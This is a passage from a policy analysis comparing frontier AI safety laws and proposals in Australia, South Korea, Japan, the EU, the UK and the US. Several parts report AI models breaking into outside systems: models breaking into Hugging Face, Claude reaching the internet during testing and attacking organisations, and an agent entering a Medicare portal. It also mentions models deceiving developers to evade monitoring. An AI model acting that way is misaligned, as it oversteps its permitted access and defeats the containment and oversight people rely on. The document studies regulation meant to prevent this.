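The duty to follow updated standards would allow the other five duties to change, so the government could respond to new risks without passing a new act each time. This is sensible when models change within months, but a company signing a 15-year lease on a data centre would be accepting rules that nobody has written yet. The government could reduce that uncertainty with notice periods and a requirement to consult. Australian ministers usually make such detailed rules as legislative instruments, which either house of parliament can normally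 disallow. This would give developers and critics another way to object.

### Three sets of rules for one company

Adding the frontier duties gives the package three parts. The data centre requirements apply to large sites, the training conditions apply to training in Australia, and the frontier duties apply to developers that operate there. Different companies therefore face different combinations of the three.

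An American developer that only runs finished models at a large Queensland site would come under the data centre requirements and the frontier duties. If it also trained models there, it would have to meet the training conditions. If it instead served Australians from Singapore and had no site in Australia, only the frontier duties would apply. An Australian firm that trained a small model for hospitals, using a small rented space in a data centre, might fall under the training conditions alone, unless the government sets a minimum size for those conditions to apply.

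Each part can also fail separately. EconoTimes reported on 10 November that the government had set no date for introducing the frontier legislation, although it had already named early 2027 as its target for the standards. A single bill would preserve the bargain of investment in return for conditions, but the copyright dispute could then delay the safety duties, which have fewer opponents. If the safety duties had their own bill, parliament could pass them quickly, but developers would have less reason to accept them willingly because the duties would no longer be part of a deal that also gave developers something they wanted.

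### The regulator and the AI Safety Institute

Legislation would first have to establish the regulator that would enforce the frontier duties. Its standards would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press story in The New Indian Express. The government has spoken of penalties for non-compliance and not of prior approval, though "want to operate" could also describe a licence that a company needs before it enters the market.

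Australia already has a public body that studies advanced models, the AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in November 2025 and planned to open in early 2026. The institute evaluates new AI technologies and advises industry regulators and companies, according to Cyber Daily's *Albanese government to stand up new Australian AI Safety Institute*. The government pledged A$29.9 million for it, according to Michael West Media's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*. That is about one seven-hundredth of the investment Anthropic was discussing with the Treasury.

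The institute could use its testers to examine models, and the regulator could use its legal powers to act on the results. However, developers now share information with safety institutes partly because doing so carries little legal risk, and they may share less if findings can lead to fines. The government could instead give the regulator its own testers and leave the institute as a research and advisory body. Australia would then have to recruit two teams of specialists, even though the companies it regulates pay far more than the public service. A single team with clear legal powers to demand access is probably better for a country of Australia's size, because it would not need developers' goodwill.

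The regulator also needs a definition of the companies it oversees. If the bill covers only developers of the "most technologically advanced models", as the announcement does, the group will change with every major release. A company could then leave the regulator's oversight by falling a few months behind its rivals, even though its older models would be as dangerous as before. The bill could avoid this by continuing to cover models that have already qualified, or by setting a threshold for capability or training compute.

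### The parliamentary committee

Both houses of parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, *From patchwork to playbook*, 2026). Its members came from both major parties and had until 30 November to finish. They sent the Prime Minister early advice on 12 October because of the Medicare incident.

In that letter the committee asked for more than the government later announced. It wanted independent experts placed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. These experts may notice problems that a company has not reported or does not recognise, whereas an outside evaluator sees a model when the developer hands it over. But they would learn trade secrets, and it is hard to see how Australia could insist on placing them in San Francisco without the American government's agreement.

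The committee also recommended early access for the security agencies as a condition for companies that train models in Australia. None of the six duties provides for this, although it could become one of the training conditions. Because the condition would depend on where a company trains, one that trained in Queensland would have to show its newest models to the agencies, while a competitor that trained in Texas and sold to the same Australian customers would not. If the purpose is to protect Australians from dangerous models, the condition should apply to both. Limiting it to local training makes sense if companies are giving access in return for Australian land and power, but the agencies will then see only the models of companies that choose to come.

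The letter also asked the government to review copyright settings and to immediately review the protection of its own data. Better protection on government portals works against every model, including those whose developers are beyond the reach of Australian law. The letter also proposed a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI that could rapidly examine new regulation.

*‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (The Queenslander, 2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator was worried about interference. The letter still went beyond government policy on several points, so any vetting does not seem to have removed the uncomfortable recommendations.

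The committee published its final report in the week before its deadline, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported both data centres and frontier training in Australia. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, it also called for national standards on their energy and water use, computing capacity reserved for domestic users, and conditions on companies that train advanced models. Reserving capacity would address a common complaint that a country can supply the land and power for a data centre its own researchers cannot use.

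Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* covers the rest of the report. The committee backed an AI safety regulator, which it noted Albanese had already announced, and proposed a dedicated parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It heard that workers often feel managers impose AI on them, and asked the government to encourage earlier consultation. It also recommended help for small businesses that want to use AI but lack the money or staff, and payment for creators whose work trains models. Most of these proposals concern the use of AI and would not affect a training site.

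The recommendations do not bind the government. The earlier Senate committee published its final report in November 2024, and the government did not formally reply until April 2026. The same delay would put the reply to this committee in 2028, a year after the planned legislation. This committee's report will matter mainly if ministers use it when drafting the bill or senators use it to propose amendments.

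### Too weak, too vague or too heavy

Some critics think parliament and the government have been too gentle with the companies. Toby Walsh, the University of New South Wales professor who doubts the value of foreign training sites, wrote that it was "disappointing" that the committee had not asked Kwon harder questions. At a later hearing, the deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why Walsh had not supplied the questions beforehand (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Duniam's retort does not answer the criticism, since a committee with the power to call witnesses can prepare its own questions. But the committee's letter, sent days after it heard Kwon, was fairly tough on the AI industry, which counts against the idea that OpenAI had charmed the committee.

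Local technology firms object to the government's priorities. They told a parliamentary hearing that Australia should build its own AI from scratch and not rely solely on American companies that train there. They also wanted the government to buy from Australian suppliers, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements (Hendry 2026, *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*). Part of the disagreement is about the word "sovereign". PM&C's consultation paper counts partnerships with leading foreign developers as sovereign capability, along with developing and adopting AI at home. An American training site near Brisbane therefore helps to make Australia sovereign under the paper's definition, but makes little difference under the local firms' definition because the owner can still leave or withdraw its models. The firms have the stronger argument about control, but they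 would need many years and a lot of public money to match the American developers.

The criticism that the proposals are vague is the hardest for the government to answer. It has promised clarity, faster approvals and a "simple, consistent regulatory framework", but developers cannot yet tell from the announcements whether their models are covered, what the penalty for a breach would be or how quickly they must report an incident. Some vagueness is normal before a bill, but it is a bigger problem than usual here because the government is also asking companies to commit billions of dollars and has said it will keep updating the rules.

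The government answers concerns about the burden by arguing that the duties will build trust and so attract investment. OpenAI's evidence gives this some support, since Kwon told the committee that the company would back mandatory reporting of incidents like the one in June. Large developers already publish safety frameworks to comply with laws elsewhere, so publication in Australia should add little to the burden. Independent evaluation could add much more if Australia refused to accept tests done for other governments and each country ran its own. The government could avoid most of that extra burden by recognising foreign evaluations that meet its standard and testing only for risks that others have not examined, such as attacks on Australia's public systems.

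## Promotion and duties in one act: South Korea and Japan

Australia's government has promised a law to attract AI developers and set terms for them. South Korea and Japan already have laws with both aims. South Korea's, in force since January 2026, gives the government some power to enforce its terms. Japan's, passed in 2025, gives its government almost no such power, and in November 2026 the government outlined a bill that would give it more.

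### What South Korea offers

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, merging 19 bills into one, according to the OECD's entry on the *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Article 1 lists human rights and dignity, quality of life, and national competitiveness as the act's aims, as translated in the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, describes the act as the first national law to combine a strategy, an industrial policy and a regulatory framework.

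South Korea's act has more articles on promotion than on regulation. The chapter on industry has 17 articles and the chapter on ethics and trust has ten, according to the official English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute, KLRI (2026). Four of those ten cover ethics principles, voluntary committees, public trust and help with certification. The industry chapter covers policies on training data (Article 15) and AI data centres (Article 25), along with start-ups, skilled staff, research institutes and "AI clusters".

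Most of these articles require ministers to make policies. They don't entitle any particular company to money, land or electricity, and the amounts depend on later plans and budgets. A developer choosing a site for a training run therefore can't use the act to estimate how much support South Korea would provide.

Parliament began amending the act before it took effect. On 31 December 2025 it passed changes that defined "training data", gave AI research institutes a legal basis and enlarged the national AI committee, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. More amendments took effect on 21 July 2026. They require public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and they support people at a disadvantage in using AI, as the newspaper 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports. Nearly all of these changes extend the act's promotional side.

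### South Korea's duties for the largest models

Article 32 matters most for frontier developers. According to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, it applies to systems above a very high level of training compute that also meet criteria set by the science minister, who must consider the state of the technology and the degree of risk. The developer must identify, assess and reduce the system's risks, prepare for incidents and report to the ministry.

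The ministry's draft notice on safety sets the reporting deadlines. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a developer would report within three months of confirmation (presumably confirmation that the system is covered) and every year after that. It would have one month to report a material change or a new risk, and seven days to report a serious incident. OpenAI took about three months to disclose the Medicare breach. Under the draft notice, it would have had seven days if a covered model had entered a Korean portal and the ministry had classed the incident as serious.

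The act's other duties mostly concern products. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and they have further duties for "high-impact" systems in areas such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans. These rules could cover a hospital's diagnostic software even if it took little compute to train.

Article 32 applies to training only indirectly. The compute used in training brings a system under the duty, but Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes the act as covering developers that "develop and provide" AI. A company that trained a frontier model in South Korea and kept it for its own researchers could argue that it had not provided AI and so was not covered. The EU's rules have a similar gap.

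The act also applies outside South Korea, so foreign developers can't avoid its duties by training models elsewhere. Under Article 36, a large foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a domestic representative to deal with the government on its behalf.

The maximum administrative fine is only 30 million won (about US$20,000), whether a company fails to appoint a representative, fails to tell users about AI, or defies an order from the ministry. The ministry cannot fine a company directly for breaching Article 32. It must first investigate, find a violation and order the company to stop or correct it, and it can impose a fine only if the company disobeys.

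The government announced a grace period of at least a year, so it does not plan to impose even these fines before January 2027. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that the government has spent the first year issuing guidance and helping companies adjust. The article covers an event at which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised the Korean approach as an example for other countries. AWS sells AI services and benefits from lenient regulation, so its praise is weak evidence that the approach makes anyone safer.

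The ministry has also used detailed rules to soften the act. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the original text protected people affected by AI decisions, while the ministry's rules shifted protection towards "users", including companies that deploy a system. When a bank uses a model to refuse a loan, the developer now has duties towards the bank, which may control the system more than the developer does, and the applicant has less protection. Park thinks this misplaces responsibility. The presidential AI council has called on parliament to amend the act.

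This episode makes the statute a less reliable guide to a developer's future costs. The ministry lightened the burden without a vote in parliament, and a later minister could presumably use the same powers to increase it.

### What Japan's act contains

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. Under Article 3, AI promotion should maintain the country's ability to research and develop AI, partly for national security (*Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology*, official translation, Japanese Law Translation, 2025). The article also calls for transparency to prevent misuse, which can lead to crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

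Japan's Prime Minister chairs a headquarters that includes every cabinet minister. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, which the cabinet then adopts. The government drew up the first plan in December 2025 and released a draft revision about six months later. It was concerned about cyberattacks that use advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. The revision proposes closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers. The government can revise the plan this quickly because doing so needs only a cabinet decision, but the plan doesn't bind companies.

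Article 12 is the most concrete promise to developers. It requires the government to expand large computing facilities and data sets and to share them widely with research institutions and companies. Like South Korea's act, it gives no amounts. A university group could do useful work on shared machines, but a frontier developer would almost certainly need its own.

In return, Article 7 requires companies to cooperate with the government's measures. It covers anyone who intends to develop or provide AI products or services, so it can apply to developers that have nothing to sell yet. The text does not mention foreign companies, but debates in the Diet, Japan's parliament, indicated that it should apply to them, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*.

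Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act lets the government study AI trends, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. The act has no penalties. If a developer refuses to give officials its test results, they can ask again or criticise the refusal publicly.

The government has used the same kind of persuasion for training data. In August 2026 it published draft rules urging developers to disclose how they collect this data, and the rules also cover overseas companies that provide AI in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). The government has since adopted the rules, but the public is sceptical because they are not binding, according to Amber V's *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (2026).

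The sceptics have some evidence. A government working group on the act noted in November that some companies had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. It did not name the companies or the inquiries, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), so it is hard to tell how serious the refusals were. Still, the act's design depends on cooperation, and companies withheld it at least occasionally within about a year.

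### Japan's plan to add penalties

Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to amend the act. The government had not yet submitted the bill to the Diet. Most of the reasoning is in the working group's outline of 18 November.

The new duties would apply to providers of AI services capable of playing a central part in serious harm, such as a cyberattack or an attack with biological weapons. Providers would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend safety measures and, if necessary, order them. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, would get a larger role. A Kyodo news agency report relayed by IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026) says the government also has in mind AI that gets out of control.

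The working group chose what it calls indirect penalties. If a company releases a model without checking whether it helps people make a pathogen, the company has neglected its duty but faces no penalty yet. It becomes liable if it refuses to give the government information or does not fix the problem when told to. This gives a careless company a chance to correct its mistake, which is fair when correction is still possible but much less useful if someone has already copied the instructions for making the pathogen or downloaded the weights.

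Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports that the proposed penalties include a fine of up to 100 million yen (about US$628,000) and up to a year in prison for individuals. Companies with inadequate safety measures would also face on-site inspections. The maximum fine is about thirty times South Korea's but still tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The threat of prison would probably matter more to executives who travel to Japan.

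Coverage would depend on a model's capability and its use in Japan, but the outline sets no figure for either. Foreign services that reach a certain level of use there would be included. A company that only builds another developer's model into its own product would mostly fall under existing laws, because the working group thinks the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

Six companies gave the working group their views. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for frontier developers, with one evaluation and one report that every country would accept. Google asked the government to avoid imposing duties before release and to limit incident reporting, for example to cases that had actually caused serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that domestic companies would bear the burden if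 foreign services were exempt. The outline addresses this concern by covering foreign services.

### The two countries compared

The South Korean and Japanese acts differ most in what the government can compel, and much less in what a foreign developer would gain by training models in either country.

| Question | South Korea, in force | Japan, in force | Japan, planned amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
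| Does it reach training? | Indirectly, for very large systems whose developer also provides AI | Yes, through a general duty to cooperate | No, it would cover services used in Japan |
| What does the state promise? | Policies on data centres, training data, staff and research | A basic plan, with shared computing and data | No change to the promotion policy |
| What can the state compel? | Risk reports, a representative and compliance with orders, backed by small fines | Nothing under penalty | Reports and compliance with orders, backed by fines and possibly prison |
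| What does a foreign developer gain by training there? | Possible state support | Possible access to shared computing and data | Nothing further |

Moving training to South Korea or Japan would hardly change a foreign developer's legal position. In South Korea, the developer would have to file the same safety reports, but it would not have to appoint a representative if it had an office there. Japan's main legal advantage for training is a copyright exception, which the AI Promotion Act does not change.

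Neither government makes its support for training conditional on the safety duties. Under the act, a Korean developer could miss its deadline for a risk report and still benefit from a data centre policy. The closest link is in public purchasing, where Korean agencies must give preference to high-impact products that have had an impact assessment. This preference matters to a company selling diagnostic software to public hospitals, but it has little bearing on where a company trains a frontier model. If Australia ties copyright certainty or faster approvals to its training conditions, it will be trying something that neither country has tested.

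### Are light duties enough?

Both governments had reasons to start with light rules. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) summary *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) describes Japan as behind in developing and using AI, and sets the goal of making it the easiest country in which to do both. According to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024), a government panel argued in December 2024 that the law should regulate only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily. A country with few frontier developers has little to gain from heavy rules on training, and it may lose its first training site if those rules deter investment.

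Park also argues that general AI laws, like those of South Korea, the EU and Vietnam, tend to repeat duties that companies already have, because harms from AI vary by field and are often hard to separate from older harms. For example, if a bank uses software to discriminate, a financial regulator can deal with it as discrimination.

This argument is convincing for loans and medical devices but weak for the most severe risks. No existing regulator supervises a general-purpose model that could help customers with anything from writing a poem to breaking into a power company. Sector laws also tend to apply after something has gone wrong in their sector. Japan's working group drew roughly this distinction. It wants to leave most AI problems to existing laws and add new duties only for unknown risks and for harm on an unprecedented scale.

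Critics of light duties can also point out that neither act requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release or to obtain government approval. The Korean ministry receives the developer's own account of the risks, and a developer that underestimates a danger will probably report it as small. If Japan also grants Google's request, its duties will begin only at release.

The working group also considers it inappropriate to regulate AI development itself. If the Diet follows that view, a company could train a frontier model in Japan, use it only internally, and have no enforceable duty to tell the government that it exists.

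## Safety duties on the developers of frontier models

Japan's working group considers it inappropriate to regulate AI development. The European Union already regulates it, at least for models that a developer intends to sell there. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the severe risks it could create in the Union. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft and tampering.

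The Act gives each duty only a sentence or two. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign it must always examine four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must comply with the Act some other way, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU.

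### Before training

An EU regulator first receives the two-week notice described earlier. The two weeks run from when the developer knows that its model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer that settles its plans just before training could meet the deadline after training has begun. If the developer has signed the Code, it then has four weeks to finish its safety and security framework and five more business days to send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

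In the imaginary 35-day run described earlier, a developer that finished its estimate the day before training began could send the notice on day 14 and complete the framework on day 42, a week after the run ended. The delay matters more for newcomers, which the Commission knows least about, because the largest developers already have frameworks from earlier models and only need to update them. In either case, the Commission can ask questions but can't stop the run from starting.

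The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes slightly closer to requiring a permit. Under the bill, a large developer could not legally "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without an up-to-date statement on file at the Commerce Department, naming the company's main owners and the people who answer officials' questions. The bill gives officials no ground for rejecting a complete statement. The penalty for training without one is US$10,000 a day, or US$350,000 for the 35-day run, which is a very small sum for a developer with 100,000 chips.

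The bill defines a "large" developer as one that, over three years, has revenue above US$50 million and spends at least US$1 billion on AI. A start-up below the revenue threshold would not have to register or publish a framework, but would still have to report incidents.

### During training

Developers that sign the Code agree to run quick, often automated tests at points they choose in advance, such as after using a certain amount of compute. They also agree to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. This is the closest thing the EU has to a condition that could stop a training run, but the developer sets the limits, runs the tests and decides what the results mean.

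The EU's AI Office gets no regular reports during a training run. It can request information and demand measures to reduce a risk. It might argue that pausing training is such a measure, but its strongest powers under the AI Act, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, make sense only for a model that is on the market or about to be.

The FRONTIER Act would expressly let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development. The largest developers would also have to give a licensed outside verifier ongoing access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier would report at least every six months, so a whole training run could take place between two reports. But if new capabilities showed that an earlier favourable finding was wrong, the verifier would have to tell the government within seven days.

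### Use inside the company

Two incidents in the summer of 2026, neither involving a customer's use of a model, showed why this stage matters. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Whether EU law covers such incidents is unsettled. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Act exempts research and that lawyers have questioned whether it applies to a model that escapes from a test. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

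The Commission can reasonably argue that its duties apply before release if the developer later sold the model in the EU, because its guidelines count a model's life from the start of the main training run. A developer could hardly claim to have managed a product's risks if it ignored a break-in by the same model during testing. The argument is much weaker for a model that the company never intended to sell. If the Commission loses, its duties will have little effect before release, when a new model is least understood.

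The American bill avoids the problem by explicitly covering internal use. A large developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use every three months. Officials would rely mostly on the developer's own account, except at the largest companies, where the licensed verifier would also have to examine internal use.

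### At release

Under the Code, a developer must give the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The report describes the model, the test results and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim version by that day and the full report up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may not see the complete evidence until three weeks after release.

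The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but developers that can rely on it have little reason to help end the shortage.

The Commission can act before it receives the report. It can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Acting before release is most useful when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because once thousands of people have downloaded them, a recall order reaches almost none of the copies. If customers use a model only through the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off when the Commission orders a recall.

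The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish a report on a model's risks before or at release, and another if it later made the weights public. Neither report would need anyone's approval.

### After an incident

The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets the deadlines at two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. The American bill would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical incident from when it reasonably believes one has occurred, and 24 hours to alert the police if lives are at immediate risk.

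The bill's definition of an incident includes theft of weights, loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could argue that an agent that entered the Medicare portal while working on its assigned task was overzealous but not out of control. Even if OpenAI filed a report, it would go to officials in Washington, and the bill doesn't require them to pass it on to the Australian government.

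Regulators also need ways to learn what developers leave out of their scheduled reports. An employee who has seen a failed containment test is probably a better source than any of those reports. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office now has a complaint form for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model.

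### How the EU has used its powers

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but did not change these powers.

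The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how they monitor a model after release. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another and then fine the company for failing to answer.

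On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told journalists that developers should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In a November follow-up, it asked how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed, and it asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

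By early December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission has received answers from developers and made a public threat, but has announced no fine or order against either company. This pace is normal for European regulation, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released new models in the meantime. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

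### Britain's ten gaps

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests models that developers agree to hand over. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute but points out that it is not a regulator. Because developers cooperate voluntarily, the institute may not see a model before release or hear about an incident. The committee lists ten gaps in British law, which also make a useful checklist for other countries.

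| Gap in the UK | EU, in force | FRONTIER Act, US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Developers set their own limits under the Code | Defines catastrophe as over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over US$1 billion in damage |
| Legal power to get access to models | Yes | Through licensed verifiers, at the largest developers |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Outside testing under the Code, with exceptions | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest |
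| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Partial and disputed | Quarterly risk summaries and emergency orders |
| Safety evidence before release | Model report due by release | Public report due by release |
| Mandatory incident reports | Yes | Yes |
| Power to stop a model | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Suspension of development, internal use or release |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | No separate approval | New report when a developer publishes weights |
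| Liability and redress | Complaints, but no compensation under the Act | No new claims against developers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Confidential channel | Confidential reports, but no protection from dismissal |

The gap in the law on training and internal use includes the lack of what the committee calls "enforceable containment". Containment means keeping a model from reaching outside systems while its developer trains and tests it. British officials can advise a developer to disconnect its test machines from the internet, but no frontier law lets them require this or check that the developer has done it.

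On verification, the committee is concerned about what happens when the institute and the developer disagree. If the institute finds that a model can help an amateur make a nerve agent and the developer replies that its filters prevent this, the developer can still release the model, as it could under Australia's announced evaluation duty.

The committee's summary describes the missing power to stop a model as a power to "restrict or halt deployment". If the government took that wording literally, a minister could block a release but not a training run. A breakout during training would then fall under the containment rules, which would need their own penalties and power to order a pause.

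The committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's reach. Britain would therefore have to rely mainly on where a developer trains or sells its models. A test based on headquarters would still achieve more in Britain than in Australia, because Google DeepMind is based in London.

To close the gaps, the committee suggests combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A general duty would cover dangers that nobody has listed yet, but developers would be unsure what it required until a court ruled, a complaint companies already make about Australia's "responsibility for serious risks". The report doesn't bind the government, which normally replies to select committees within two months. *Human Rights and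 the Regulation of AI* (2026), a September report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, also examines testing by regulators before AI reaches the market.

### Bills in the US Congress

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It grew out of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader draft by two of the sponsors. The current Congress is about to end, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control both chambers.

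The bill follows the basic model of California's SB 53, under which developers publish a framework and report incidents. It adds annual audits, licensed verifiers and emergency orders. In exchange, states could no longer impose their own disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting duties on developers. One sponsor, Scott Peters, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. States could still protect children and consumers and regulate companies that use AI.

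The power to issue emergency orders is the bill's most unusual feature. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency the order can come first.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request.
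3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model suspended, the Secretary must issue a final order before then.
4. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. The developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington.

If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the decision comes on day 40, the Secretary has only five days to issue the final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, he or she can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

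A suspension order would normally also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not evade the order by distilling that model into a smaller one. Violations could cost US$10 million a day, and deliberate violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

The power would be of limited use during training because it covers only "imminent" risks, which the bill defines as "present or impending". A half-trained model that shows skill at designing viruses may be alarming, but the harm depends on who uses it months later, and a developer's lawyers would argue that such harm is neither present nor impending.

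The bill also leaves a gap in enforcement when a model receives a poor assessment but there is no emergency. The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks and recommends corrections, and the developer must then state what it has done or intends to do in response. The bill sets fines for failing to respond or for misleading officials, but apparently none for openly rejecting the advice. Officials could also raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation but not lower it, so a dangerous model that needed less compute would not be covered.

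Other House bills would do less to impose safety duties on developers. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* page describes a bill to help the federal government identify AI risks and coordinate with industry, but mentions no duty on developers. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025) covers a bill that would temporarily block certain state AI laws while the government prepared a national plan, before Congress had agreed on federal conditions.

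Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which it circulated privately in Congress before Politico published it in October. The bill would also let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of harming more than 50 people or causing more than US$1 billion in damage. But the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Outside evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence.

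Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the draft would make dangerous models much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This seems likely, since the developer would choose and pay the evaluator. The FRONTIER Act also lets the developer choose, but an evaluator that passes unsafe models can lose its licence.

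There is more to say on both sides of the objection about courts. A judge protects a developer from an official who wants to punish it for political reasons, and a court can act within hours in an emergency. But the government would still have to prove its case while the model kept running, often with evidence that only the developer holds. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order comes before the hearing, which suits a fast-moving danger better. Critics also attacked the draft for overriding state laws, but the FRONTIER Act overrides state laws on the same three subjects. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part of the draft because the wording was "not precise enough".

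### Disclosure or a standard that can block training

These differences reflect a disagreement over whether developers should only have to publish and follow their own safety plans, or the state should set a standard and stop training runs that don't meet it.

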